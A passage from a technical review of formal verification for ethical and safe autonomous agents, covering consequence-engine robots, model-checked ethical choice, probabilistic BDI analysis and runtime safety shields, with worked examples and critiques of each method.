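The agency attributes the change of direction to the rapid advance of AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main application. Proving things about software is much easier than proving them about a power station or a virus, because a program is already a set of exact rules. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software too, but doubts that it can replace work on making AI systems themselves safe.

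Faster proofs don't help if the statement being proved is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that programs that translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often change the meaning. A verifier can then give false assurance by correctly proving a statement that differs from the one intended.

World models present a similar difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that learns its own model, improving its predictions through experience while building a simplified symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. Earlier research had shown that the error from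 such a simplification can be measured. Learned models would reduce the amount that people have to write down, but an agent that learns from experience may have to encounter a danger before it can predict it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also arise in the sensors, the agent's memory, the evaluation of predicted outcomes or the execution of the plan.

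## A robot that predicts the outcomes of its actions

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), published ten years before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a small robot that chooses its next move using a world model, a simulation of itself and its surroundings. A component called the "consequence engine" runs the simulation. Kowalski's agent predicts an action's result by looking for a written clause, whereas this robot calculates the result from rules about how things move, so nobody has to write a separate clause for every place it might drive to.

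### The person and the hole

Suppose a robot and a person are near a hole that could kill either of them, and the person is walking towards it without noticing. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible moves and scores the result for both the robot and the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted result |
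|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the moves that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move with the lowest score for the person. Here it moves ahead to the right and blocks the person's way. A robot that only had to keep itself safe would have let the person fall.

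Moves also count as "equally safe" when the robot cannot help the person. If every move scored 10 for the person, the robot would choose the move safest for itself.

The rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, allowing a human to come to harm. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would call their robot ethical.

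### The experiment

The team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and the others stood in for people. The stand-ins drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but they could not detect the hole, which existed only in software.

The engine ran twice a second. Its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to follow about 30 moves for 10 seconds each. With so many moves to compare, the team replaced the if-then rule with a sum that gave each move a score. A move scored better if it took the robot towards its goal, and better still if it took it towards someone in danger.

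On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When one other robot stood in for a person, the first robot rescued it every time by driving into its path and making it swerve. These rescues relied on the other robot avoiding obstacles, and a person who pushed past would still have fallen.

With two people heading for the hole, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes one of the runs in which it saved neither as "really great dithering". The two people started at the same distance from the hole, so the engine had no basis for choosing between them, and the robot tried to reach both. It succeeded as often as it did because small random differences in starting times and positions sometimes made one person's danger appear first, and the robot went to that person. If it had time afterwards, it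 saved the other one too.

The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of whom the robot was trying to save. Starting afresh helps when a prediction is slightly wrong. For example, the simulator assumes people walk in perfectly straight lines, and new predictions correct the resulting errors as the robot gets closer. But it also means the robot has nothing like an intention in Bratman's sense. A robot that committed to one rescue would probably have saved somebody more often.

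Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between the two people because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. That is reasonable for an experiment, but few ethical theories imply that losing both people is better than choosing one at random to save.

### A version for the model checker

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield set out to prove that an engine of this kind makes the choices its designers intend. The original Python program mixed ethical scores with distances to the goal. The team rewrote the engine as a separate component that AJPF, the model checker from the satellite work, could search. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that this meant replacing numerical measures, such as how close someone was to danger, with logical reasoning about how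 severe an outcome was and who suffered it.

The new engine first gets the outcomes of every available action from the simulator and attaches them to the action as notes, such as "human, hole". It then filters the actions using a priority list, here humans followed by robots. It adds up the severity scores for humans under each action, keeps only the actions with the lowest total, and filters those in the same way for robots.

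In symbols, let *S*(*h*, *a*) be the total severity of the outcomes predicted for *h* if the robot performs action *a*. Then

keep(*h*, *A*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : *S*(*h*, *a*) ≤ *S*(*h*, *a*′) for every *a*′ ∈ *A*}

and the engine's final selection is keep(*robot*, keep(*human*, *A*)).

Suppose a robot wants to reach a charger on the far side of the hole while a person walks towards the edge. It has four actions:

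| Action | Outcomes for the person | Total | Outcomes for the robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | falls | 10 | none | 0 |
| Drive round the hole to the charger | falls | 10 | none | 0 |
| Block the person well before the edge | collides | 4 | collides | 4 |
| Block the person right at the edge | collides | 4 | collides and falls | 14 |

The lowest total for the person is 4, so the first filter keeps the two blocking actions. Of those, blocking well before the edge has the lower total for the robot, so the second filter keeps only that action. If several actions had passed both filters, a separate rule would have picked the one that took the robot closest to its goal.

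This method can be too strict, because no benefit to the robot can outweigh any harm to a person. If the robot has to choose between brushing against someone, which scores 4 for the person, and driving into the hole, which scores 0 for the person and 10 for the robot, it will drive into the hole. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for cases like this.

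Adding up scores can also give strange results. If the simulator reports each person separately, three low-speed collisions total 12 and one person falling totals 10, so the engine would let one person fall to avoid the three collisions.

### The grid

The team tested the new engine in a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

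AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because in some runs a person fell in. The hole sometimes lay directly between the robot and a person at its edge, so the robot could not reach that person in a straight line without falling in first.

The team therefore checked the narrower property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen into the hole. AJPF confirmed this for both people. It is a little surprising that the robot never had to choose which person to save. This was because whenever both were in danger on this grid, the hole blocked the robot's path to the second person.

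That was an accident of the set-up, because the robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until that person had moved at least once. By then the robot had already gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and the hole was in the way. The team used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that the first person never falls and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875.

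The engine ranks the two people equally because its priority list puts both under "human", so the rule that sends the robot towards its goal determined which of them fell. Winfield and colleagues had refused to let engineering settle whom to save, but this rule did so unintentionally. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good safe squares.

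The robot on the grid always saves somebody, whereas the real robot saved nobody in about 42% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude simulation, in which the robot can cross the arena in one step. Both robots put people first but have very different success rates, so a proof about a robot's priorities is little help in predicting how many people it will save.

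### The engine on its own

The team also checked the engine without the grid. It had to select from four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄. In place of a simulator, a small program gave each action a random selection of four outcomes: the human falls, the human collides, the robot falls and the robot collides. Each action can have any of 16 selections, which makes 65,536 combinations for the four actions. AJPF explored all of them and proved statements such as these:

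- if the engine selects *a*₁ and predicts that the human will fall, it also predicts that the human will fall under *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄;
- if the engine selects *a*₁ and predicts that the robot will fall, then under each of the other actions it predicts that the human will fall, the human will collide or the robot will fall.

The first statement means that the engine never selects an action with a predicted human fall when it could select one without. The second means that it lets the robot fall only when every alternative is at least as bad by the engine's ranking. The team proved similar statements about collisions. These results cover every combination of the four outcomes, but each outcome is either present or absent, so they do not cover a choice between harming one person and harming two.

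The proofs do not show that the robot's predictions are correct. The statements held in this check even though the predictions were random, and they would also hold for a robot whose simulator put the hole a metre to the left of its real position. That robot would select the action with the best predicted outcome and might drive a person into the real hole.

In this design, the simulator determines what state an action brings about. Unlike written clauses, a simulator can work out the results of combinations of actions that nobody thought to list. But it can predict only the kinds of harm its programmers included. If the household agent's simulator modelled heat but not gases, it would predict that closing the window and lighting the heater would produce a warm, safe bedroom. Even a simulator that included carbon monoxide would fail to predict the danger if it simulated only the next 10 seconds.

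Some newer designs learn part of the prediction from data. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines learned risk estimates with symbolic rules to control a robot arm. An engineer can still read the rules, but if the rules depend on the estimates, a bad estimate can lead to a wrong result, just as a bad simulation can.

### One move ahead

The engine evaluates each action separately, so it cannot predict when a harmless action will leave the robot with only harmful ones. For example, the grid robot's first move, to the far corner, hurt nobody but put the hole between the robot and the second person.

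*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises consequence engines for judging only single actions or short plans, and proposes judging a machine's whole course of behaviour. Its method keeps a running total of how far the machine has departed from acceptable conduct, which could catch harm that builds up in small steps. The total alone would not have warned the grid robot, because the robot's first move broke no rule.

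The engine also scores a given outcome as equally bad in every context. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be too simple for a robot in a home, where a duty to report something may conflict with someone's privacy.

### A later version on humanoid robots

In 2015, the model checker examined a rewritten engine rather than the program that ran the real robots. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the part that makes ethical decisions as a BDI agent in Python and used a translator to convert that code automatically for AJPF.

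Their robot first considers the tasks that its ordinary controller suggests, rather than simulating every point it could move to. If all of them would let a person get too close to danger, a planner proposes three places where the robot could intercept the person. The agent then ranks the tasks by Asimov's laws, with human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. In one demonstration, the robot obeyed an order to walk up to a dangerous object. In another, it received the same order but first stopped a second robot, which played the person, from reaching the danger.

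With two tasks to compare, AJPF took under a minute to verify that the agent followed each law, and explored 1,192 states. With three tasks, the team stopped the search after a week. They then assumed that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. With this assumption, each check took 64 to 77 hours and covered 1,708,076 states.

Without this assumption, AJPF quickly found cases where the agent selected no task because no task beat all the others. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that comparisons based on real distances are always consistent. In the rescue demonstrations, the robot compared five tasks: two objects it could walk to and three interception points. The proofs compare tasks in pairs, so they would probably extend to five, but the model checker did not confirm this.

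### Choosing the least unethical plan

The consequence engine ranks actions by who gets hurt, while a related agent for unmanned aircraft ranks plans by the principles they would violate. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical because engineers have already checked them against the Rules of the Air. If the agent runs out of ordinary plans, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the principles it might violate. The agent then picks the least unethical plan.

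Each principle has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation. The agent first compares the worst violation in each plan. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations they have at that rank, then moves down to the next rank. For example, an aircraft that is low on fuel and has found no safe landing site might have these options:

| Plan | Ranks of the principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
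| Land in a field with people | 5, 2 |
| Land on an empty public road | 4, 2 |

The field with people is the worst option because colliding with people has rank 5. The other two options both risk damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. The field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, which the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

The team used AJPF to check a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, and each of the agent's plans for avoiding it could succeed or fail. The team proved that if the agent's chosen plan violates a principle, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious, so the agent carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only when it has no ethical plan left. Each check explored 54 states and took less than half a minute.

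The theorem covers only what the agent "knows", which depends on the planner's labels. The team wrote the labels for these scenarios by hand. If a planner overlooked the people in a field, the agent could land on them without violating the theorem. The team's later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), therefore says that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

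This agent is more sensitive to context than the consequence engine. It has separate principles for each phase of flight, since moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air. However, the designers must know every context in advance, and the agent can be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, the agent might have no way to compare principles from one with principles from the other.

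A mistake in the earlier paper shows how much the agent's choice depends on the ranks. In another of its scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail before take-off, and it can turn left over the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or continue straight towards a manned aircraft. According to the text, hitting the manned aircraft has the highest rank, so the agent turns left. But the printed program lists the ranks in reverse, and by the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue straight. If an engineer wrote the properties to match the reversed ranks, AJPF would confirm that the agent obeyed them.

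### Which properties to check

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of property that an ethical agent should have. The first is that the program correctly applies its ethical theory, as in the check of the four abstract actions. The second is that the theory and its rankings are the right ones, which engineers can test with scenarios where people agree on the answer. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, the team checked every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

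Their example of a smart home shows why the second kind is necessary. The home follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. Among other things, it forbids using a bad result as a means to a good one. The home can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate, but people can leave only if they can see. Its designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe 10.

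When a fire broke out at night, the home did not evacuate anyone. People needed the lights on to get out, but turning them on had a negative value. The principle forbade using a negative result as the means to safety, even though the benefit was ten times the harm.

The program had applied its theory correctly, so the first kind of check would have passed. Some researchers suggest that the people affected by such a system could approve its values in advance. Dennis and Fisher doubt this is enough, because each value and rule looked sensible and many people would have missed the consequence. A check that the home always evacuates people in a fire, day or night, would reveal the problem.

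The developers of the home could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on. It would then be a side effect of the evacuation, like the dental patient's pain, rather than a means to it. This would get people out of the house, but the home's decision would depend on how its designers divide one event into separate results.

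Scenario checks help less when people disagree about the right answer, as they might about which of two people to save. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one alternative, which is to compare the machine's choice with an ethicist's. The result then depends on which ethicist the engineers ask.

Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) recommend that designers who can foresee the situations a machine will face settle its moral choices in advance and evaluate them while they build it. They recommend leaving explicit ethical reasoning to the machine only where its surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for this. Engineers will also find it hardest to write a good set of scenarios for those surroundings. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI's development, but somebody would still have to choose the properties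 to verify.

### Who sets the priorities

All these agents receive their priorities from someone else. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) expect designers, users and regulators all to want to influence these priorities. They mention that Germany's transport ministry planned a basic ethical policy for driverless cars that would put people before property and forbid classifying people by characteristics such as age or size. Such a policy would help a car choose between hitting a wall and hitting a pedestrian, but it wouldn't help the car decide which of two pedestrians to hit.

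Whoever controls the priorities can also misuse them. In the example with the charger, suppose someone puts the robot ahead of humans in the priority list. The first filter now keeps two actions, waiting and driving round the hole, because both are safe for the robot. The person falls either way, so the second filter also keeps both actions, and the robot drives to its charger.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this kind of change with two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other had the correct answer and predicted how each of its own actions would affect the result. It first scored actions by the person's outcome, and it pointed to the correct button whenever the person headed for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the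 robot scored actions by its own outcome. It went to the correct button itself and got in the person's way. When they instead put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the robot pointed to the wrong button.

They conclude that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A manufacturer could exploit its customers, a user could choose dangerous settings, or a hacker could turn a fleet of cars into weapons. They accept that people can also hack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that these robots are much harder to turn into weapons. Their argument is most convincing for robots that wouldn't otherwise need to predict what people will do. A driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid them, so removing its ethical rules would still leave an attacker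 with much of what they needed.

Verification gives some protection against tampering. The statements that AJPF proved about the four abstract actions refer to the human and the robot separately, so they would fail for an engine with the order reversed. But this helps only if someone checks the program running on the robot, and an attacker can change it after the check. Vanderelst and Winfield consider having each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and switch them off if they don't match. They doubt that this would stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys. A robot that switched off its ethical rules would also no longer try to stop anyone from walking into the hole.

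## Unreliable actions and changing surroundings: probabilities and run-time checks

The satellite proofs included broken thrusters but didn't account for how often thrusters break. Someone deciding whether to rely on a robot usually needs to know how often it will fail, and a proof about every possible run doesn't provide that rate. Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder, Michele Sevegnani and Mengwei Xu, at the University of Glasgow, found a way to calculate an agent's chance of success before it runs. Angelo Ferrando and Rafael Cardoso address the same unreliability while the agent is running, using "safety shields" that check each command in a plan and stop any that would break a rule.

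### Actions that may fail

The Glasgow team uses CAN, the BDI language with declarative goals, in which each action comes with lists of the beliefs it adds and removes. An action in standard CAN has only one result. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, gave each action several possible results. If B is the set of the agent's beliefs, and result *i* removes the beliefs R<sub>*i*</sub> and adds the beliefs A<sub>*i*</sub>, then the action changes B to

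(B \ R<sub>*i*</sub>) ∪ A<sub>*i*</sub> with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where the probabilities add up to 1. For example, moving a product in a cheap bag might add the belief "success" with probability 0.9 and "failure" with probability 0.1.

The probabilities are only for analysis, and the deployed agent doesn't use them. An action's results are changes to the agent's beliefs because this model contains no separate outside world. The agent therefore always knows when it has dropped a product, and the calculated probability of success is the probability that the agent will come to believe it has succeeded. A robot that sometimes fails to notice a dropped product would succeed less often than the calculation suggests. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) adds uncertain beliefs, such as those from noisy sensors.

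### From an agent to a probability

To calculate these probabilities, the team first translates the agent into a bigraph, a kind of diagram introduced by the computer scientist Robin Milner. A bigraph records which things are inside which others and, separately, which things are linked. For example, two phones can be in different rooms but on the same call. In *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) represent the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans in four separate regions.

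Reaction rules then replace one pattern in the diagram with another. The rule for performing an action finds the action in an intention, removes it and updates the region that holds the beliefs. If an action can have two results, each has a weight, such as 9 for success and 1 for failure. The program BigraphER turns the weights into probabilities and applies the rules until it finds every state the agent can reach. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, then calculates the chance of reaching a state with a given pattern, such as one where the robot has stored both products.

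The team proved that every rule of standard CAN corresponds to a finite sequence of reaction rules. This makes the results reliable for CAN as its designers defined it, but a buggy interpreter could behave differently. AJPF has the opposite weakness, because it checks a working interpreter that may depart from the language's definition. *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) presents a tool that checks CAN programs for syntax errors, runs them and model-checks them automatically.

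### Fixed policies and open choices

A BDI agent often has to choose between several usable plans, or decide which of its intentions to work on next. If it makes these choices by a fixed policy, which may be random with set probabilities, the agent is a Markov chain, in which every possible next state has a known probability, and its goal has a single probability of success. If the designer leaves the choices open, the agent is a Markov decision process, and a model checker can find the choices that make success most or least likely.

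Suppose the household agent has to warm the bedroom one afternoon. It can close the window and let the sun in, which warms the room enough 60% of the time, or light the gas heater, which works 90% of the time. If one plan fails, it tries the other. But the sun sinks while the agent waits for the heater, so the sun plan has only a 20% chance if the agent tries it second. Three fixed policies give these probabilities of a warm bedroom:

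- sun first: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96
- heater first: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92
- toss a fair coin: 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.94

With the choice left open, the tool reports a maximum probability of warmth of 0.96 and a minimum of 0.92, and recommends trying the sun first. But this order could poison someone, because if the sun plan fails, the window is already shut when the agent tries the heater. The probability of lighting the heater in a closed room is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0 if the agent tries the heater first. A designer who asked about both properties would probably accept a slightly lower chance of warmth, but the tool maximises only the property it is given.

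### The packing robot

The team's main example is a robot that has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they get too warm. Standard bags are cheap but work only while the product is cool, and the robot drops 10% of the products it moves in them. Premium bags never fail. One product will spoil after 8 steps and the other after 12, and every step spent on one also brings the other closer to spoiling.

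Archibald and colleagues compared six policies for choosing which product to work on next. These are the results when the robot always uses its preferred bag:

| Policy | Saves both | Only product 1 | Only product 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First in, first out | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Round-robin (one step each in turn) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, weighted by urgency | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
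| The same, but wrap both before moving either | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| The same, also allowing for the steps still needed | 0.97 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Round-robin loses both products every time, even though it gives them equal turns. The basic urgency policy gives each product a weight of 1/(*d* + *p*)³, where *d* is the number of steps before it spoils and *p* is the number of steps the robot has already spent on it. At the start, the weights are 1/8³ and 1/12³, so the robot chooses the first product 77% of the time. The team learned from the results, without experiments on a robot, that this favoured the first product too strongly, which led to the two improved versions.

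The model measures time in steps, not seconds, which can affect the results. Archibald, Calder and colleagues repeated the study in *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, using deadlines of 10 and 14 steps and a more detailed model of how the agent takes on new tasks. Round-robin now always saved the second product if the agent took on both tasks before working on either. If the agent chose at random when to take on each task, round-robin still lost both products 80% of the time. A designer would need to know how long each step takes on the real robot before relying on any of these results.

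The team also raised the failure rate of standard bags from 10% to 90%. Under the most-urgent-first policy, the chance of saving only the first product fell from over 90% to below 40%, while the best policy's chance of saving both fell by no more than 20%. The team credits the agent's "smarter" choices for the smaller drop, but it also explains that the best policy switches between products so much that the robot is more often too late to use a standard bag. The robot then uses a premium bag, which never fails in this model. The model leaves out the price of the bags, so it can't show whether the extra reliability is worth the money.

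Even with only two products, BigraphER took from 52 seconds to almost five hours to build the models, which had between 19 and 697 states. The team considers these times acceptable at the design stage.

### Finding the best choices

Because a designer may never think of the best policy, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023) left the packing robot's choices open in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*. They also made its actions less reliable, so that wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a standard bag and 10% with a premium one.

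| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance of saving both products | 0 |
| Highest chance of saving both | 0.6561 |
| Highest chance of saving both with two standard bags | 0 |
| Highest chance of saving both with at least one standard bag | 0.3969 |

The highest chance is 0.9⁴, because the robot has to complete four actions with premium bags. PRISM also produced a strategy that achieves it, in which the robot wraps the more urgent product, wraps the other, and then moves them to storage. With one standard bag, the best chance is 0.7² × 0.9². The minimum of 0 means that some sequence of choices always loses at least one product.

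The best policy in the earlier study saved both products 98% of the time when the robot also varied its choice of bag. Here, the best possible strategy saves both only 66% of the time, mainly because premium bags can now fail. Both sets of failure rates are illustrative, so a factory would need to measure its own before deciding whether to buy the robot.

In a second example, a rover must do experiments at two sites and return to base. The minimum probability of completing both visits is 0, even though its movements never fail. The rover can drive to site 1, switch to its other intention before doing the experiment, drive to site 2, and switch back. CAN discards plans that have failed, so the rover can eventually run out of plans for moving. The maximum probability is 1, but the first strategy the model checker Storm found included pointless journeys. When the team also minimised travel,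 Storm produced the obvious strategy of finishing one site before going to the other.

In the printed rover program, the plan for driving from site 1 to site 2 also ends with the experiment for site 1, which looks like a typing error. The calculation could fail to reveal this mistake if the model counts a site as finished when the rover completes its plan, as the packing models do for products. It would then reveal the error only if the experiment's precondition prevented the rover from doing it at site 2.

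Agents could also make such calculations while they work. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes LISA, a BDI design that a program can translate into a PRISM model. The agent uses the model at run time to predict events and choose a strategy. A method that can take hours to build a model of two products would be much too slow for this.

### Surroundings that change by themselves

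In the packing and rover models, new conditions arise only as the agent takes steps. But weather can change, and other people can undo what an agent has done. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues have the designer write a function that lists, for each state of the surroundings, the states that could come next. At the start of each reasoning cycle, the surroundings move to one of those states, and the agent perceives it before taking a step. The checker explores every possibility without assigning probabilities.

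The agent's actions now change the surroundings instead of its beliefs, and it learns the result only by perceiving it in the next cycle. An agent that turns on a heater no longer believes the room is warm just because its program lists warmth as an effect.

The team tested the method on a drone that patrols an area until it detects an object, then returns to base. In harsh weather, it is supposed to park and wait. The checker found two ways in which the drone could fly home in harsh weather:

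- The weather turned harsh and the drone began to park, but it then detected an object. This achieved its patrol goal, so it stopped dealing with the weather and flew home.
- The weather turned harsh just after the drone had detected an object, and its plan for returning did not check the weather.

The team changed the patrol goal so that it succeeds only in good weather, and made returning to base a declarative goal that the drone pauses in harsh weather. The new design passed the check. It had 282 states, up from 167, and took about two minutes to build. Neither design is certain to finish its mission, because the drone may never find an object, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to leave.

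The method of Archibald and colleagues covers every sequence of events that the designer's function allows. They say that this covers all possible environments, and they want to assess agents "under all circumstances", but the function can leave events out. In the drone example, only the weather and the presence of an object can change by themselves, and harsh weather always clears after the drone has waited. The drone perceives everything correctly, and its flight home is a single step, so a storm can't begin halfway. The battery never runs out because the function doesn't include that event.

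The Liverpool team's stand-in environment can send any combination of the chosen percepts after each action, so it makes fewer assumptions about the order of events and would include a storm that never ends. The Glasgow function excludes impossible sequences and should therefore produce fewer false alarms, but a designer who wrongly believes that a sequence is impossible will exclude a real danger.

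### Safety shields

*Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) describes a shield as a sandbox around a plan. A shield does not need a model of how the surroundings change. The developer writes a rule in temporal logic and attaches it to the plan. A program turns the rule into a monitor, a small machine that reads events one at a time. For a rule that an event must never happen, the monitor needs only two states. It stays in the first until the forbidden event arrives, then moves permanently to the second. This monitor can report that the agent has broken the rule but can never confirm that the agent will always keep it, so its verdict is "inconclusive" until there is a violation.

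The full version, from Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, works as follows:

1. When the agent starts a shielded plan, the shield starts an empty record of events.
2. Before each command, such as an action or a change of belief, the monitor tests whether the command would break the rule.
3. If it would, the agent does not carry out the command, and the plan fails.
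4. The agent undoes what the plan has done so far, in reverse order, using a list of opposite actions from the developer.
5. The agent tries the goal again with a plan it has not already tried.

A context condition applies only when the agent chooses a plan, but a shield applies until the plan ends and can also cover the order of events. Jilk's output filter also checks each proposed action, but it replaces a forbidden action with a single permitted one, while a shielded agent looks for another plan.

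In Ferrando and Cardoso's example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its fast plan is to drive from waypoint 1 to waypoint 3 through waypoint 2, and its alternative is to go through waypoint 4. The shield on the fast plan requires radiation readings to stay low. If the reading at waypoint 2 is high, the plan fails, and the rover drives back to waypoint 1 and tries the other route.

The rover measures the radiation only after it arrives, so the shield does not keep it out of the contaminated area. In the printed program, the shield blocks the command that would record the high reading as a belief. The agent avoids the rest of the route, but unless another part of the program records the reading, it has no belief that waypoint 2 is dangerous, and a different plan could later send the rover there again.

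Ferrando and Cardoso add a second shield that compares two sensors. The visual inspection should report a leak if the radiation is high and an intact barrel if it is low.

The checks require fairly little computation. Adding shield code to about 1,000 plans took less than half a second, and the extra running time grew in proportion to the number of commands. The agent slowed most when many shielded plans were nested inside one another. These tests used dummy actions, so they measure how much time shields add, not how many accidents shields prevent.

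### Interference from other agents

The 2023 shields record only events from their own plan. They would not help the hungry agent that loses its money on the way to the shop, because losing the money is not a step in its plan. Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025), extend the record to events from the agent's other plans and from other agents. The new shields also suspend an intention that breaks a rule instead of making it fail, since the problem may go away.

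If the violation comes from outside the plan, the program automatically generates a "recovery shield", a condition for resuming the intention. The shield waits for the opposite of the first event that broke the rule and of every event recorded after it. For example, if another agent added the belief *b*, the intention resumes when something removes *b*. This version covers beliefs and goals but not actions, because actions are often hard or impossible to reverse.

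The evaluation consists of one case study. A person asks an assistant agent to book a dentist's appointment at 15:00, then tells it that the time is no longer free because a friend has suggested going to the cinema. The shield suspends the booking. When the friend cancels, the person tells the assistant that the time is free again, and the assistant finishes the booking.

In the printed program, however, the assistant sends its request to the dentist before it learns of the conflict. The shield suspends the assistant's intention but does not withdraw the request. If the friend had not cancelled, the dentist could still have confirmed an appointment that clashed with the film. To prevent this, the developer would need a plan for cancelling the request.

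The formal rule for resuming also has a problem, because once the agent has broken a rule that something must never happen, no later event can undo the violation. Ferrando and Cardoso's definition keeps the old events in the record when the intention resumes, so the shield would still be in violation even after the time became free. Their prototype did complete the booking, so it presumably starts checking afresh when the conflict ends.

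Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that a recovery condition may include unnecessary requirements. If an unrelated message about the weather arrived after the conflict but before the suspension, the assistant might also wait for that belief to disappear. They also acknowledge that a suitable condition may not exist, and they assume that the agent can observe every relevant event.

### Estimates, observations and alternatives

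The Glasgow calculations need accurate probability estimates, which are hardest to get for rare failures. If a heater malfunctions once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no malfunctions. The designer might then enter a probability of zero, and PRISM would calculate, correctly for that input, that the accident never happens. A shield doesn't need these estimates, because it blocks a forbidden command however rarely the command would cause harm.

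But a shield can act only on events in its record. Suppose the household agent's heater plan has a shield with the rule "never light the heater after closing the window". If the agent closes the window in the afternoon and starts the heater plan that evening, the shield will not stop it from lighting the heater, because the shield's record is empty when the plan starts. The shield could work if the agent checked the window during the plan and the rule also forbade lighting the heater after finding the window closed.

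Blocking a dangerous command may also leave the agent in a bad position. Irreversible actions it has already taken may have caused harm, as when a rover enters a contaminated area or an agent releases gas. Ferrando and Cardoso are therefore too optimistic when they write that the only side effect of such actions is that the agent may have fewer alternatives. If no untried plan remains, the goal fails, and what happens next depends on whether the developer has written a plan for that failure. Such a plan is especially important for an aircraft, which can't stop safely in flight as a rover usually can.

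A designer could use the Glasgow method to estimate how often a shield will leave an agent without an alternative. If each of the nuclear rover's two routes has a 10% chance of high radiation, and the chances are independent, both will be closed 1% of the time. But if a single leak usually contaminates both routes, the figure could be close to 10%.

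## Language models as the source of beliefs, goals and plans

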